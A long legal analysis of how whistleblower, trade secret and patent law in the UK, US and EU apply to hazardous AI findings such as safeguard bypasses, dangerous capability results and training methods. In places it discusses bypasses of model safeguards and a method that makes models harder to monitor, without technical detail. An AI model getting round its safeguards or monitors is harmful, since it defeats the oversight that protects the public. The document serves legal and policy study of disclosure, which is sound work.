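The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect whistleblowers in every state. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

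The bill also covers reports of security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. An employee could therefore tell a regulator that a lab guards its models badly, and such a report would help keep hazardous findings secret. The definition refers to AI systems, so it is less clear whether the bill would cover a report about a lab that protects its models well but is careless with its training methods.

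Whistleblowers could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act, but not to journalists or the public. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and would have to show only that the report contributed to the employer's decision. This standard matters because employers can usually point to another reason. No contract could waive these rights. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company says her objections had nothing to do with it, which she disputes.

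#### Progress in Congress

The bill has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A Senate vote to start debate on the defence bill failed 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill on its own by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In early December negotiators were about to release a final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet clear whether that bill would include the whistleblower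 amendment.

#### What critics would change

The most detailed criticism of the bill has come from its supporters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which would require a whistleblower to show both that the danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly. The company could then point to almost any response, however cosmetic, as proof that the report was not protected. Federal employees have been covered by the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades without that extra condition.

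The condition would most discourage early warnings about capability results. If a researcher tells Congress about a dangerous result on the day the lab confirms it, the lab has hardly had time to respond, so the researcher might have no protection until the lab responds inadequately. The researcher would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which reduces the problem, but a careful lawyer would still advise waiting.

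The bill also leaves a gap for evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and a researcher at a nonprofit that tests a lab's model is usually not on the lab's payroll. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. A precedent is *Lawson v FMR* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court held that a law protecting staff of listed companies also protected employees of their contractors. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would also leave out unpaid red-teamers and academics. Labs can withdraw access from any of these people who find something inconvenient.

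Both groups of critics also want the bill to penalise AI companies for imposing silencing agreements, even if nobody tries to enforce them, because a void clause still frightens an employee who does not know that it is void. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had a similar power since Dodd-Frank, and one such case ended in a penalty of $18 million. The critics want the bill to state expressly that taking back an employee's equity counts as retaliation.

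Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure where reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. For hazardous findings, this proposal needs the most careful drafting. Unless it required each piece of information disclosed to be necessary, as the EU does, it might protect someone who published a working method along with the warning.

### One researcher, two disclosures

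Suppose a researcher on a lab's safety team learns from a test that an unreleased model can give expert help with a biological weapon. Managers have rejected the researcher's objections and plan to release the model anyway. The researcher could report the test and its result to a regulator, or post the test procedure online so that anyone could confirm the result.

| Rule | Telling a regulator that the result exists | Posting the method online |
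|---|---|---|
| English public interest defence | Probably protected, following *Egdell* | Almost certainly not |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 | Protected if the regulator is on the list and has the right remit; otherwise under stricter conditions | Very unlikely to be reasonable |
| US trade secret immunity | Only if the researcher suspects a violation of law and reports in confidence | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Protected if the result points to a breach of EU law | No, because the method is not needed to reveal the breach |
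| California's SB 53 | Protected, since the researcher's job is to assess such risks | No |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Protected if the researcher reasonably believes that the lab responded badly | No |

The letter to the regulator is the easier case, but its contents still matter. In London, the researcher could describe the result and offer the procedure separately if officials need it. In California, the obvious recipient is the state attorney general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that such reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and that the attorney general must strongly consider risks to public safety before passing them on. If the lab had told the public that the model was safe, the researcher might also suspect a breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The trade secret immunity could then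 apply too.

The researcher who posts the procedure could also argue that the lab will probably deny the result, and that people outside can't test the denial without the method. In *Lion Laboratories* the documents themselves were the evidence. But the researcher can prove the point by giving the procedure to a regulator or an independent expert, whereas posting it also helps anyone who wants the weapon. An English court would probably grant an injunction, and the lab could dismiss the researcher. None of the statutes in the table would prevent either.

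If the regulator does nothing and the release date is a week away, the researcher might tell a newspaper the result but leave out the method. In England, *Lion Laboratories* would support the newspaper's public interest defence, and the Employment Rights Act might protect the researcher because they had already told their employer and the regulator. In California, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would cover a conversation with a journalist. The newspaper could almost certainly print the story, but the lab could still dismiss the researcher and sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement.

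## Trade secret statutes

Trade secret statutes can give a lab more remedies than contract and equity do. For instance, a court may order the destruction of products made with a stolen method. But every version of the statutory definition requires the information to be valuable because it is secret, which is a serious obstacle to protecting a finding that is dangerous but has no such value.

### The definitions side by side

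In the United States, trade secret law began as state law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* still treated it mainly as state law. Nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model text. In May 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act added a federal civil claim to the criminal provisions of the Economic Espionage Act, and both are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The European Union adopted *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* four weeks later. The UK copied the directive's definition of a trade secret into *The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018*, which remained in force after Brexit.

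| Element | UK regulations and EU directive | US federal law | Uniform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it | Others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means | As in federal law, though California's version leaves out the second half |
| Value | Commercial value because the information is secret | Independent economic value, actual or potential, from secrecy | As in federal law |
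| Precautions | Reasonable steps by the person lawfully in control | Reasonable measures by the owner | Reasonable efforts |

A trade secret must not be generally known in the relevant field, which for a training method means the research staff of other labs. A method can still be secret if one or two rivals have it. The EU Trade Secrets Directive also protects information that is secret only "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so it can cover a new training recipe that combines published techniques.

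The same rule makes a safeguard bypass harder to protect. The people who normally deal with bypasses include hobbyists who share them online, so a bypass that has circulated on their forums is probably no longer a trade secret, even if hardly anyone else has heard of it. Equity might protect it for longer, because it considers how accessible information is to the general public.

The regulations make reasonable security measures a condition of protection, which is new to English law. Under the older law, as HSF Kramer's *Trade secrets added protection in force* (2018) explains, a company's security measures were only evidence that its information was secret. The law firm CMS finds almost no English authority on which steps are reasonable, so it relies on the advice in *Faccenda* to limit copies, share on a need-to-know basis and mark documents. It warns that marking everything "Confidential"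 makes the label less meaningful. IPWatchdog's *Developments in UK Trade Secret Litigation for 2025* (2025) raises the question of whether judges will also examine a company's cyber security and its rules on staff use of AI tools. A lab that left a dangerous test procedure on an open server might therefore have no statutory claim against whoever copied it, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

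The UK and EU rules let anyone who lawfully controls a secret sue over it. An evaluator that devised its own test procedure can therefore protect that procedure. The maker of a flawed product does not control information about a flaw it doesn't know exists, so any claim over an unreported flaw belongs to the lab whose model found it.

### Danger without commercial value

The training method easily meets the value requirement, since rivals would pay for it. The software flaw has a stronger case than one might expect, because its price depends on secrecy. Bounty schemes and brokers pay for a flaw only while the product's maker does not know about it. A judge might still hesitate to protect that price if the likely buyers were criminals.

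The score and the procedure behind a capability result need separate treatment. The procedure took skill to develop and could save a rival months of work. The score may also interest rivals if it shows which line of research is promising, but a score showing that a model can help someone make a weapon has little market value of its own.

A safeguard bypass is the hardest kind of finding to fit within trade secret statutes. A lab pays bounties for bypasses, which proves that it values them, but it does so because they help it repair its safeguards, and it could make those repairs even if everyone knew the technique. Keeping the bypass secret prevents a loss but doesn't earn the lab anything.

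A lab could try to get around this by treating the bypass as knowledge of what fails. The official comment on the Uniform Act extends the definition to negative results, such as expensive research proving that a process does not work, because a competitor who learned them could avoid repeating the work. That is a strong argument for protecting a log of failed training runs or abandoned safeguard designs. It is weaker for the bypass itself, which would do little to help a rival build better safeguards. If the bypass also works on the rival's models, the rival would want it for testing, and potential value is enough under American law. But a responsible lab would probably warn its rivals about such a technique for free, so it would be awkward for the lab to argue in court that the technique is worth money.

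A lab might also argue that information is commercially valuable because a leak would damage its business. The directive's preamble gives this argument some support, since it covers information whose disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. A lab loses customers and engineering time when a bypass becomes public, and an alarming capability result may delay a product. The UK regulations do not reproduce the preamble, but English judges can use it to interpret them. The argument from business harm is probably the best one available in Europe, but it would also make every embarrassing fact, such as a failed audit, a trade secret. The preamble limits protection to information that the holder has a "legitimate interest" in keeping confidential, and a judge could use that phrase to protect the bypass but not facts that are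 merely embarrassing. No English court has yet done so. American law has no equivalent passage, and the argument is much weaker there.

The federal wording suggests a bolder claim, that a bypass is valuable because attackers could make money from it. Since 2016 the information has had to be unknown to another person "who can obtain economic value from the disclosure or use" of it, which describes a fraudster who could use a bypass to run scams. But this reading would give a technique useful for fraud more protection than one useful only to a terrorist who wants no profit, a result Congress is unlikely to have intended.

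A case about the Church of Scientology also counts against the argument that danger alone can make a finding a trade secret. The church won an injunction to stop a breakaway group from using stolen copies of its scriptures, arguing that followers who read them too early would suffer spiritual harm. In 1986 the federal appeals court for California set aside the injunction, holding that this was not the kind of value that makes a trade secret. Physical danger is far easier to prove than spiritual harm, but the court objected to the type of value, and a lab relying only on danger would face the same objection.

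A lab's lawyers would therefore avoid claiming the bypass alone as the secret. They could instead claim the whole file of test notes, which contains methods and results that a competitor could use. That might work against someone who posts the file, but it would help less against someone who describes only the bypass in their own words.

### Wrongful and lawful ways of getting a secret

The directive prohibits acquiring a trade secret by copying or accessing files without permission, or by other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. It also prohibits using or disclosing a secret acquired that way, or doing so in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. A third party is liable if they knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the secret came directly or indirectly from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. This is close to the notice rule that the Court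 of Appeal applied to Trailfinders' customer lists.

American law likewise covers people who know or have "reason to know" that a secret was stolen, and it adds a rule for accidental disclosure. If a lab emails its training recipe to the wrong address, a recipient who realises the mistake may not use the recipe unless they had already materially changed their position, for instance by building a product around it in good faith.

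Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful in all these systems, as they are in equity. The directive permits the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a publicly available product, so a customer who finds a bypass in a released model usually has the same freedom as in equity, unless a contract forbids the testing. The rule may also help a developer that trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. It is unsettled whether mass questioning counts as honest testing, and the answer may depend on whether the questioner used false accounts.

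The freedom to reverse engineer a product does not protect someone who used confidential information instead. In *Kerry Ingredients v Bakkavor* (2016), which CMS describes, a supplier told a food company how it made its infused oils, for safety and regulatory purposes, and the company used the details to make its own oils. The company could have worked out the process by trial and error, but the High Court held that this would have taken considerable work and granted a springboard injunction. An evaluator that receives a lab's procedure to carry out a safety assessment is in the same position.

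### What the UK regulations leave to equity

In the UK, regulation 3 makes acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret unlawful if it is a breach of confidence, rather than copying the directive's list of unlawful acts. The regulations supply a definition, some time limits and a list of remedies, but liability still depends on the old equitable rules. *Trade Secrets 2025* (Dagg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets out the *Coco* test and the statutory test side by side. According to IPWatchdog, claimants usually plead both breach of confidence and the statutory claim, along with contract claims, and the claims tend to succeed or fail together.

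A trade secret holder may also seek the remedies of an ordinary confidence claim where these are wider, so long as the court respects the directive's safeguards, which include the freedom to reverse engineer and the exception for revealing wrongdoing. The regulations do not affect information that falls outside the definition. According to CMS, a business that cannot prove it took reasonable steps may still win a claim for breach of confidence, and the same should be true of one that cannot prove commercial value. In England, a lab with a dangerous bypass that has no commercial value can therefore still rely on *Coco*, but would face its difficulties with "useless" information and detriment.

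An American lab has fewer alternatives to a trade secret claim. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act replaces most other civil claims for taking a trade secret, except contract claims. California courts have held that the state's version also displaces claims over confidential information that turns out not to be a trade secret. If the bypass is not a trade secret under California law, the lab may have only its confidentiality agreements to rely on.

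### Orders, seizures and damages

The regulations, which the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO reproduces in full, let a judge ban the use or disclosure of a trade secret before trial. The judge may instead let the defendant keep using the secret if they deposit a guarantee, much like the royalty payments in *Coco*, but may never accept a guarantee in return for permission to disclose it. This is sensible for hazardous findings, although a method that makes models harder to monitor can do damage through use alone. When deciding whether to grant an order, the judge must take into account the legitimate interests of third parties and the public interest where these are relevant. The judge can therefore consider the danger a leak would pose to someone, even though that danger does not help to prove that the information is a trade secret.

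After trial, the court can order the recall or destruction of "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. This could be the most useful remedy against a rival that has already trained a model with a stolen method. It is unclear whether a model that customers reach only over the internet counts as goods, and CMS knows of no case that tests the provision's details. The directive's preamble suggests that someone who acquired the secret innocently might pay compensation instead of having to stop using it, but not if continued use would be likely to harm consumers.

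A lab that sues a competitor may have to show its method to one of the competitor's staff, because at least one individual from each side must have access to the evidence. The regulations forbid everyone involved from using or disclosing what they learn, but this duty ends if the court rules in a final decision that the information was not a trade secret. If a lab sued over a bypass and lost because it could not show that the technique had commercial value, it would need the judge to use other powers to keep the technique secret.

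American civil remedies include injunctions and damages, which a court can triple for wilful and malicious theft. An injunction cannot stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. The Attorney General can also ask for an injunction, so the government could act to protect hazardous findings even when the lab preferred to avoid publicity.

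The most drastic civil measure is a seizure order. The judge can grant one without hearing the defendant, but only in extraordinary circumstances. The applicant must show, among other things, that the defendant has the material, would evade an ordinary order, and would hide or destroy the material if warned. Federal officers carry out the seizure, the court keeps any storage device off the internet, and a hearing must follow within seven days. A seizure could stop a departing researcher who has a training recipe on a laptop, but it would not help if the recipe were already on a forum. The judge must also weigh the applicant's loss against the harm the seizure might do to the defendant and to others. The UK regulations implicitly require the judge to consider people who might suffer if the secret got out, but this statute does not.

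### Crimes

The Economic Espionage Act created two offences. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison. The thief must intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and must intend or know that the crime will harm the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years. The offender must intend or know that the crime will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one, but the benefit need not be economic.

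Neither offence fits someone who posts a safeguard bypass for free, because that person seeks no economic benefit for anyone and the bypass may not be a trade secret. Posting the training method is a closer case. A court could find the required intent if the poster meant rival developers to profit, but would be unlikely to if the motive was to warn the public. The offences better fit someone who steals a secret to sell it, wherever the buyer is. The chapter also covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or if any act in furtherance of the crime took place in the United States.

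The UK offence is narrower in that it requires a link to a foreign power. Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without authority, if the person is acting for a foreign power or intends to benefit one. An employee who sells a training method to a domestic competitor does not commit this offence. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Dagg and colleagues describe the offence as an extra layer of protection on top of the civil law. It is wider in that it covers information one would expect its holder to protect, whether or not the holder did, so a lab's carelessness is no defence. The Act's definition of a trade secret includes information with industrial or economic value, but general knowledge of the information must reduce that value, so a bypass with no value is not covered.

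### The Linwei Ding prosecution

The leading criminal case about AI secrets, against Linwei Ding, shows the importance of proving a foreign connection. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, and in 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that planned to build systems for training large models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors presented over 2,000 pages at trial, covering Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Prosecutors also said that he had an intern use his identity badge to make it seem he was at the office while he was in China.

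Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a damaging Zhisuan document that Ding circulated, which mentioned experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued the files did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. The jury disagreed, and in January 2026 it convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called his conduct a calculated breach of trust.

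On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. He accepted that Ding had stolen the files, but found inadequate evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the charged period of May 2022 to April 2023, that the Chinese government would benefit. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria said there was "no indication at trial" that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government links. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but only in late 2023, after most of the copying.

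On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered restitution of nearly $190,000 (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it understated the seriousness of the theft. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend mainly on financial loss, which would be an even poorer measure of seriousness if the stolen technique harmed people unconnected to its owner.

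The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his theft convictions. On 19 October the State Department used a separate law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, to impose sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) describes the act as a tool against technology transfer. One of the companies, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan. Sanctions can hurt a foreign company that American courts could not easily reach, and the government can impose them without first proving its case to a jury.

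### Lawsuits between AI developers

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that engineers who left for OpenAI had taken secrets, including source code for xAI's Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left around the same time.

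The revised claim centred on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had given OpenAI a presentation while it was recruiting him. On 15 June the judge dismissed that claim too, this time without permission to amend. She held that xAI had not shown that Li revealed its secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI encouraged him to, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. Asking a candidate about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew he might be disclosing secrets. xAI has sued Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

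Given the Travel Counsellors decision, an English court might have spent longer on what the interviewers should have noticed. A claimant there still has to identify the secret and show that the defendant received it. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*, the litigator sums up the American ruling as a distinction between hiring from a competitor and stealing its secrets.

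The court never had to decide how a plaintiff could prove that a stolen method was used to build a finished model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* suggests that this might have been the harder problem for xAI, especially before xAI could see OpenAI's documents. A training recipe may leave no recognisable trace in the model it produced. A lab may therefore suspect that its most dangerous method has spread but be unable to get its case to trial.

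Apple's suit against OpenAI over recruits has gone further than xAI's, but Apple, like xAI, is trying to stop a competitor from gaining an advantage. Prosecutors in Ding's case raised national security, but they were concerned with which country would gain from Google's technology. Nobody in these cases argued that the information had to stay secret because it could hurt people no matter who held it. A lab that sued over a safeguard bypass would be the first to ask a court to consider that argument in a trade secret case between AI developers.

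## Patents and secrecy orders

A patent can be enforced even against someone who invented the same thing independently. With one, xAI would not have had to show that OpenAI misappropriated its technology, which it failed to do in its trade secret case. In return, a patent application must describe the invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it, and the patent office normally publishes that description 18 months after filing.

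The dangerous part of a hazardous finding is its description, and publishing a patent application gives that description to people who will ignore the patent. Governments faced the same problem with weapons and responded with secrecy orders, which bar the patent office from publishing an application and the inventor from disclosing its contents.

### One application for the training method

Suppose a lab asks the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), Britain's patent office, for a patent on its training method, and no government body objects.

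| Time from filing | Event | Who can read the method | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The lab files and an examiner checks for security risks | The lab and the IPO | Anyone who found it independently |
| 12 months | Deadline for filing abroad with the benefit of the first date | The lab and patent offices | Anyone who found it independently |
| Just before 18 months | Last chance to withdraw and keep the secret | The lab and patent offices | Anyone who found it independently |
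| 18 months | The IPO publishes the application | Everyone | Anyone, at the risk of owing damages later |
| Often 3 or 4 years | The IPO grants the patent | Everyone | In the UK, the lab and its licensees |
| 20 years | The patent expires | Everyone | Anyone |

When a lab applies for a patent, its method stays secret for 18 months and is then published, but the lab cannot sue anyone for using it until the IPO grants the patent. Under *Mustad*, publication also ends the equitable duty of confidence, except over refinements that a skilled reader does not need in order to use the method.

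An American applicant can keep an application unpublished until grant by promising not to seek a patent in countries that publish applications at 18 months. Otherwise, the application is usually published before an examiner rules on it. Squires (2026), the director of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), told Congress that applicants wait 22.2 months on average for an examiner's first response. A lab could therefore lose the secrecy of its method and then be refused a patent.

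### What counts as an invention

UK and European law exclude discoveries, mathematical methods and computer programs from patents, but only when claimed "as such". A model's capability score and a flaw in a software product are facts, so neither is an invention. A lab might still seek a patent on the test procedure that produced the score, or on a tool that finds such flaws.

A safeguard bypass is often just a particular wording, which is hard to patent. Even if a lab presented the bypass as a testing system, the IPO could refuse a patent on the ground that selling it would offend public policy. A defence against the bypass is a better candidate for a patent, though describing the defence in full may reveal the attack.

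The training method is the one finding a lab would plausibly patent, and its chances in Britain improved in February 2026, when the UK Supreme Court decided *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*. The case concerned a system that uses a neural network to recommend music or other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. The court held unanimously that a neural network is a computer program, whatever machine runs it, because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data. But the court also replaced the test that British examiners had used for 20 years, which looked for a new technical contribution outside the excluded categories, with the European Patent Office's approach. Under that approach, an invention passes the first stage if it involves any hardware.

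Almost any training method clears that hurdle, since it needs a computer. At the next, harder stage, examiners must set aside features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character, then ask whether what remains is new and inventive. The judges declined to say how this filtering works for programs and sent the case back to the IPO. A method that makes chips use less memory has an obvious technical effect, but it is less clear how an examiner would treat a method whose only benefit is that a model reasons better.

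American policy has moved in the same direction. US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, which has defeated many software claims. In September 2025 Squires convened a panel that set aside such an objection to an AI application, *Ex parte Desjardins*, according to JD Supra's *2025 Post-Grant Annual Report*. Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way to train a model on new tasks without it losing its earlier skills. The company's researchers had already described the technique in a scientific paper, so the application disclosed little new information.

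### What a patent stops

In the UK, the holder of a patent on a training method can stop businesses from using the method or offering it to others. Anyone may still read, explain or criticise the published application. The Patents Act also permits private, non-commercial use and experiments on the invention itself, so a researcher could test whether the method hides a model's reasoning. US courts allow much less. In *Madey v Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that even a university's research may infringe if it furthers the institution's business.

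In the UK, a rival that was using the method in good faith before the lab filed for a patent may continue using it. If several labs are close to the same result, the patent holder may be unable to stop the most advanced of its rivals.

A patent also has no force outside the country that granted it. A company could train a model in a country where the lab has no patent, then sell access to it in Britain or America. UK law covers imports of a product "obtained directly" by a patented process, but no British court has decided whether a trained model is such a product. An American appeals court held in *Bayer v Housey* (2003) that the equivalent US rule covers only physical goods, not information.

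### Patenting a technique in order to block it

Patent holders have sometimes used licences to discourage uses they consider dangerous. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its gene-editing patents to Monsanto in 2016 on condition that the company did not make gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. A lab could similarly patent a training method that makes models harder to monitor, then refuse to license it. The patent would also bar people who discovered the method independently from using it.

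Using a patent to ban a hazardous method means letting the method be published, normally 18 months after filing. The Broad Institute gave away little by patenting because scientists already knew how to edit genes, but a lab with a secret method would reveal it to developers worldwide, including those in countries where the lab had no patent. Courts also might not enforce the ban. The US Supreme Court held in *eBay v MercExchange* (2006) that a patent holder who wins does not automatically get an injunction, and a holder that never uses its invention has a weak case for one. In the UK, a company can apply for a compulsory licence three years after grant if the holder is not meeting demand. To uphold the ban, a judge would have to accept that the danger justified leaving the invention unused.

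The case for patenting is stronger if the method has already leaked. UK and European law disregard a disclosure made in breach of confidence if the inventor files within six months. US law gives the inventor a year to file after a disclosure that came from them, directly or through someone else. A lab could file soon after a leak, limit the application to what was already public, and later sue companies that use the method, even if they never owed it a duty of confidence. The lab would probably wait years for the grant, and it would still have no practical way to stop someone using the method in secret. But the prospect of paying damages for all use since the application was published might deter a large competitor.

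### Szilard's secret patent

In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Nazi Germany living in London, applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one reaction set off the next. He did not yet know which element would sustain it, but he saw that it could be used to make a bomb, so he wanted the patent kept secret. British law let an inventor assign a patent to the War Office or the Admiralty, which could keep it secret. The War Office saw no reason for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936, and it remained unpublished until 1949.

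Szilard's secrecy did not slow other scientists. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938 without having seen his patent. Szilard then asked fellow physicists to hold back results on the neutrons that fission releases, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which owed no duty to him or to the Admiralty, published theirs in spring 1939.

### Secrecy orders in the United States

*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) traces American secrecy orders to the First World War. Congress made them permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, when the coming peace treaty with Japan would otherwise have ended the wartime orders and released the inventions.

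USPTO staff first screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies and refer possible matches to a defence agency or another interested department. The current list is classified, but the 1971 version, which the government later released, included chemical warfare agents and inflatable boats. The agency's head decides whether disclosure would be detrimental to national security. If so, the USPTO must issue a secrecy order, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The mildest type of order mainly controls exports and permits filing in certain friendly countries. A second type requires the applicant to handle the invention as classified information, and a general order covers the remaining cases.

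Examination continues under an order, but the USPTO neither publishes the application nor grants a patent. Neither the inventor nor anyone else who knows of the order may disclose the invention. A person who does so deliberately risks a fine and up to two years in prison, and the applicant can lose the right to a patent. An order lasts a year, but the defence agency concerned can have it renewed as often as it thinks necessary. Applicants can ask the USPTO for permission to tell particular people, or to lift the order. The USPTO expects about 20 requests a year to allow disclosure or modify an order and five to lift one, and it passes them to the defence agency.

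An inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes. A congressional committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real", and Nestor thinks little has changed, because an inventor has to prove how much an invention would have earned if the order hadn't prevented its sale. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether any of the inventions released from secrecy orders that year had since received a patent, the USPTO had no record of one.

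Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, publishes the USPTO's annual figures:

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The total number of secrecy orders reached 6,543 in fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted that most orders cover inventions that the government paid for. A lab under a secrecy order would belong to the small group of private inventors if it had funded the research itself rather than through a defence contract.

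#### Why an order would rarely help a lab

Secrecy orders affect only people who apply for patents. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency said that an inventor under a secrecy order would not have faced one if the person had published in an academic journal instead. Someone who finds a way around an AI model's safeguards has no reason to apply for a patent, and a lab worried about its training method can choose not to file one.

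An inventor also cannot compel the government to issue a secrecy order. In *Farag v DTRA* (2007), an inventor who said he had devised a cheap, fast way to enrich uranium asked the government to make his patent application secret. The defence and energy departments refused, and he sued. The federal court held that he had no standing, because the threat from someone reading the application was "too remote and generalized". Szilard had been able to try a second department, but a lab in Farag's position would have to withdraw its application or let the USPTO publish it.

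An order on a private inventor may also be an unconstitutional prior restraint, since the information never belonged to the government. Nestor thinks the Act as a whole would probably survive but that a particular inventor could have a strong case. Getting a judge to hear it is difficult. By the time the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles raised free speech in *Damnjanovic v US Air Force* (2015), the government had already lifted their order, and the court ruled that they no longer had standing to challenge it. An inventor who sues earlier must argue the case without revealing the invention, and the government may claim that the evidence is a state secret. A lab with good lawyers would be better placed than most inventors to bring a challenge.

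### Public safety in the UK Patents Act

Section 22 of the *Patents Act 1977* gives the comptroller, who heads the IPO, two grounds for prohibiting disclosure. The first covers kinds of information that the government has told the IPO could damage national security. The second covers any application whose publication "might be prejudicial to the safety of the public". According to UK IPO's *Section 22*, the government gives no general guidance on this second ground, so the comptroller decides what falls under it.

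The public safety test fits hazardous findings much better than the American test does. If an evaluator tried to patent a procedure for getting dangerous help from a model, the comptroller would have a clear reason to act, even if the likely misuser was a lone criminal with no connection to any state. The training method is a weaker case, because the danger depends on what other developers build with it.

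Four examiners on a rota screen over 30,000 applications a year and admit that they may miss some, according to UK IPO (2022). If they find a problem, the IPO writes to the applicant within six weeks of filing. UK IPO's *National security checks on patent applications* explains that the applicant may not then discuss the contents with anybody without permission. The IPO can examine the application but cannot publish it or grant a patent. Breaking the prohibition carries up to two years in prison.

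A minister must then decide whether the secrecy should continue, and the Ministry of Defence usually does this. Except in atomic energy cases, its officials cannot inspect the application for 18 months unless the applicant agrees. A public safety prohibition lapses at 21 months if the minister has not confirmed it, so without the applicant's agreement the ministry has only three months to assess a danger that may be unrelated to defence. Once confirmed, the prohibition can last indefinitely, subject to review at least once a year. The applicant cannot appeal against the comptroller's decision. The government may pay for hardship, but only if the Treasury consents.

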